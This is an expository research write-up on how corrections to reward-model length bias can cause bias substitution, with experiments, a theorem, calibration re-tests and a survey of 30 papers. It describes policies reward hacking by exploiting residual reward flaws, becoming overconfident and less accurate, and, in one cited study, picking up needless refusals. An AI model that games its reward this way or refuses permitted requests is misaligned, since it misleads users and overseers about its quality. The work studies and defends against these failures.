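Most tests of the corrections so far used a benchmark such as RM-Bench, in which a reward model scores a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues call such a set the audit distribution. Users see answers from the policy distribution, which is what the policy writes after training on the corrected reward. The two distributions can differ a lot, because training moves the policy towards whatever still gets a high reward. A correction can therefore remove the link between length and reward in the audit while the policy gains reward through another flaw, which Lamparth and colleagues call bias substitution.

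### A length penalty and its side effects

They produced an example with a very simple correction, a fee for every token. The starting policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model with 3 billion parameters, and the rewards came from Skywork-Llama-8B. For an answer of n tokens, the policy received

r(x, y) − λ · n / 100

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. At λ = 8, a hundred extra tokens cost 8 points. The researchers trained the policy with four random seeds at each value, for 600 steps of GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several answers to the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely.

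The trained policies then answered 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions and 1,000 open trivia questions. For each trivia question, they also had to state the probability that their answer was right. A further test measured how often they abandoned a right answer when challenged.

| Measure | Starting policy | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
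| Accuracy, multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy, open questions | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The policy trained with the strongest penalty got far fewer open questions right and was slightly more confident about its answers. Its confidence also predicted correctness less well (lower AUC). Training without the penalty changed none of these measures much, so the penalty caused the damage. A team that looked only at the first two rows would miss this and report a success. Sycophancy showed no clear trend.

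Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to hedging. Hedges add words, and Skywork-Llama-8B gives hedged answers lower scores, so under a length penalty a hedge lowers the reward in two ways. This is plausible, but they did not test whether the policy's reward came to depend more on confidence.

The explanation also covers only part of the result. Confidence rose by 4 points and accuracy fell by 15, so the drop in accuracy accounts for almost four fifths of the increase in the gap between them. A reward for sounding sure explains why a policy stops hedging, but not why it gives more wrong answers. The penalty may have harmed the answers in some other way, and the change in confidence may be a minor side effect. The researchers think it unlikely that the policy refused more questions, but they did not measure refusals.

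The size of the damage is uncertain too, since the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52. Sampling 1,000 questions would by itself give an interval of only about ±0.03, so the four training runs must have differed widely. At λ = 4, the changes were at or near the edge of statistical significance.

### Five outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether any spurious feature other than the targeted one changed.

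| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

They place the length penalty in the bottom right cell, using accuracy on open questions to measure true quality and stated confidence as the other spurious feature.

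### Why an audit can't tell them apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can distinguish between success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection. Their proof uses a different starting policy for each outcome but keeps the reward model, the correction and the audit answers the same. An audit score depends only on what stays the same, so it has the same value in all four cases, even if it uses the true quality of every audit answer.

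A version of their construction shows how the outcome depends on the starting policy. Each answer has three numbers: its length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds them up, although only quality matters. In the audit answers the three are unrelated, so the developers correctly find that length has a weight of 1 and subtract length from the reward. The corrected reward is confidence plus quality, and in the audit it no longer depends on length.

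Suppose we now train a policy on it with β = 1, and the three features in the starting policy's answers follow a normal distribution, each with variance 1. Including length in the reward then raises the average of every feature correlated with length, even features with no weight of their own. Removing length from the reward undoes this, so the average of each other feature falls by its correlation with length *in the starting policy's answers*.

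| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the starting policy's shorter answers tend to be more confident and very slightly worse. Once length is no longer rewarded, the policy becomes more confident and loses some quality. In the audit answers, length is correlated with neither confidence nor quality.

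The negative correlation with confidence fits the explanation about hedging. The published proof uses a positive correlation, so confidence falls in the two middle rows. Those rows keep their labels because the definition counts a change in either direction. The word "substitution" is misleading there, since the correction has weakened a second bias and reduced quality somewhat, and no new bias has replaced the old one.

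Lamparth and colleagues point out a loophole in the theorem. If the audit answers come from the starting policy and β is known, developers can weight each answer by exp(r/β) to estimate what the trained policy would write. This works badly when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely gives, because the sample then contains few or none of them.

Ranking accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it is also unaffected by changes in the scale of the scores. If a correction halves every score, accuracy stays the same, but the trained policy changes as much as if β had been doubled. Subtracting a feature usually changes the spread of the scores, and this alone can make a policy behave differently after a correction.

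Under a companion theorem, developers can tell which of the five outcomes occurred if they know the average true quality and the average of every spurious feature, both in the answers of the policy trained on the original reward and in those of the policy trained on the corrected one. The proof is short because the five outcomes are defined by exactly these averages. Applying the theorem is hard in practice because someone has to judge true quality and decide which features count as spurious.

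### Length calibration under best-of-64

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct length bias using only the scores and lengths of the answers. For each answer, they estimate the score expected at its length by fitting a straight line to the scores of answers of similar length, giving more weight to the closest lengths. They repeat the fit with less weight on outliers, then subtract the expected score from the actual one. In their own tests, direct preference optimisation on the calibrated rewards raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate by about 7 to 9.5 points.

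Lamparth and colleagues re-tested this method on the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had examined. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from a language model with 1 billion parameters. When the answers to all the open-ended prompts were pooled, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the average absolute correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

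Correcting for length can create a bias against longer answers where none existed, as four invented answers show. Two essays of 300 and 500 words both score 5, and two replies to a simple question, 50 and 150 words long, both score 2. Length makes no difference within either prompt. Yet a straight line fitted to all four points rises by 0.78 points per 100 words, because the prompt that needs longer answers also has the higher scores. After subtracting that line, the longer essay scores about 1.6 points below the shorter one.

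The next table gives the correlation among answers to the same prompt, and how often the answer chosen after calibration beat the one chosen before it. The last two columns give the accuracy of the chosen answers on school maths problems.

| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Win rate after calibration | Maths before | Maths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% | 32.8% | 32.3% |
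| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | 71.5% | 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 71.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 65.8% | 66.2% |

Calibration helped DeBERTa, which had the strongest bias, but gave the newer models a bias against long answers. On the maths problems, it instead led all five models to favour longer answers to the same problem. A likely reason is that harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores, so the fitted line slopes downward as length increases.

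The win rates are all close to 50%, and a length-adjusted win rate is still somewhat sensitive to length. AllenAI-Llama-8B's loss of 3.6 points on maths is the clearest harm. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure confidence or sycophancy in the chosen answers, so they can't say whether the failures are substitution or overcorrection.

Removing a length direction from the activations did better in the same test. On maths, it reduced the average absolute correlation within prompts from 0.076 to 0.007, and average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of that gain came from DeBERTa, which went from 32.8% to 36.4%. The test also favours this method, because Lamparth and Fein helped to develop it and built its direction from long and short answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison that best-of-N makes. They ran the calibration at only one strength, although Huang and colleagues let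 the user choose the strength and got their best benchmark result with a stronger setting than the one tested.

### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, including many discussed in the last two sections. None reported enough evidence to show that a correction worked without side effects.

Quality fell in at least one setting in five of the works, though for two of them the evidence comes only from the re-test above. In one of the five, Singhal and colleagues balanced their preference data by length. On the question-answering data, balancing cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. A policy trained after balancing beat the ordinary one in 57% of comparisons on Stack Exchange questions, but in 44% on the machine-generated dialogues.

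Twelve works reported that the policy improved but did not track enough other features to rule out a side effect. These include Eisenstein and colleagues' work on ensembles and Liu and colleagues' work on mismatched pairs. The only feature Liu and colleagues tracked in the policy's answers was length. The remaining thirteen works did not isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality. For example, Wang and colleagues tested a reweighting method called patterning without training a policy.

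Li and colleagues are also among the thirteen, although they trained policies from two Llama 3 models and tested them on nine benchmarks. Lamparth and colleagues object that Li and colleagues' results don't separate the effect of removing a bias from general improvement on the tasks. The objection is partly justified, since most of the gain came from one trivia benchmark.

The survey shows a gap in reporting, not that 30 corrections failed. Most of the researchers had no reason to track features they weren't trying to correct. The most striking omission is confidence, which no surveyed work measured in the policy's answers, although a length penalty is likely to change it.

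### How common are these failures?

The impossibility theorem does not settle this. It shows that four suitable starting policies exist, with correlations chosen by hand, but not how often real policies resemble them. It also concerns the best possible policy for a given reward, which real training may not come close to. In the GRPO experiment, with β = 0.02 and λ = 8, the formula for the optimal policy implies that each token cut from an answer would multiply its odds by about 55, if nothing else about its score changed. The trained policy's answers were only 17% shorter than without the penalty.

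Audit scores carry some information about policies. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen, Lou and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and then optimised a policy against each. The reward models' benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the policies' results under best-of-N and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. But those reward models differed mainly in label noise, which a benchmark should detect fairly well. Corrections are harder to judge this way, because developers often measure the remaining bias on the same answers they used to fit the correction.

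Other training runs suggest that corrections go wrong in practice. Miao and colleagues, who developed InfoRM, re-tested a length penalty with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and a different reward model. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the policies' win rates still fell late in training, and the policies developed a new bad habit of refusing requests needlessly. The evidence for that habit is a set of examples, with no measured comparison to policies trained without the penalty.

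*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained four policies on a learned reward for maths problems, each time subtracting a different share of a fitted length curve. Without correction, answers became 35.2% shorter during training. With progressively stronger corrections, answer length changed by −4.2%, +12.8%, and finally +33.6% when the full curve was subtracted. The researchers regard both extremes as exploitation of the reward, since answers were not more correct for being shorter or longer. Subtracting the whole curve replaced one length bias with the opposite one, much as calibration did for some reward models under best-of-64.

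Two studies of reasoning models suggest overcorrection. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), a penalty on reasoning longer than 8,000 tokens made a model's reasoning much shorter, but accuracy on the study's main benchmark fell from 24.6% to 20.9%. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply adding a length penalty to a reward for correct answers often makes performance worse. Long reasoning helps on hard problems, so substitution isn't needed to explain these results. The rewards also did not come from human preferences.

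The tests of corrected reward models in this section each used a single reward model. Averaging would probably not prevent the confidence problem, because all five reward models in Fein and colleagues' tests gave hedged answers lower scores. Substitution may matter more for ensembles, though nobody seems to have tested this. Averaging leaves mostly shared biases, so when developers suppress one, the policy has mainly the others left to exploit.

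### What to check

Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a correction should:

- Use the corrected reward for best-of-N selection or a short training run, and compare the answers with those that the original reward produces.
- Do this with at least two starting policies from different model families, since the starting policy can decide the outcome.
- Measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy in those answers, along with correctness, and use a judge that doesn't share the reward's criteria.
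- Measure how the reward depends on a feature among answers to the same prompt, as well as across all prompts.
- Report how widely the scores spread before and after the correction.
- Try weaker versions if quality falls. If one of them improves on the original reward, the correction was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried real information about quality.
- Fit the correction on at least two audit sets, such as one labelled by people and one by a language model.

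The last check matters because the audit set can determine what the correction does. In a simulation, Lamparth and colleagues changed only the average value of the targeted feature in the audit answers, and the same method went from a success with a side effect to a harmful substitution.

Best-of-N takes the least compute to start with, but it is a less demanding test than training because it can only choose among answers that the starting policy already gives. Training runs need several seeds, given how much the four runs at λ = 8 differed.

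Sycophancy is on the list partly because it is linked to length. Lamparth and colleagues took the Reddit posts in Cheng and colleagues' study whose readers had sided against the author, and analysed 14,375 answers to them from eight language models. Answers that endorsed the author were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour agreement. The link is only a correlation, and it did not appear when the models gave just a verdict on who was at fault. The length penalty in the GRPO experiment also did not make the policy noticeably more sycophantic.

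Passing all of these checks shows only that no measured feature took over. Automated searches, like the one that found Skywork-Llama-8B's preference for triple spaces, could suggest more features to measure. These searches also rely on a fixed set of prompts and answers, so developers would have to check for each new feature again in what the trained policy writes.
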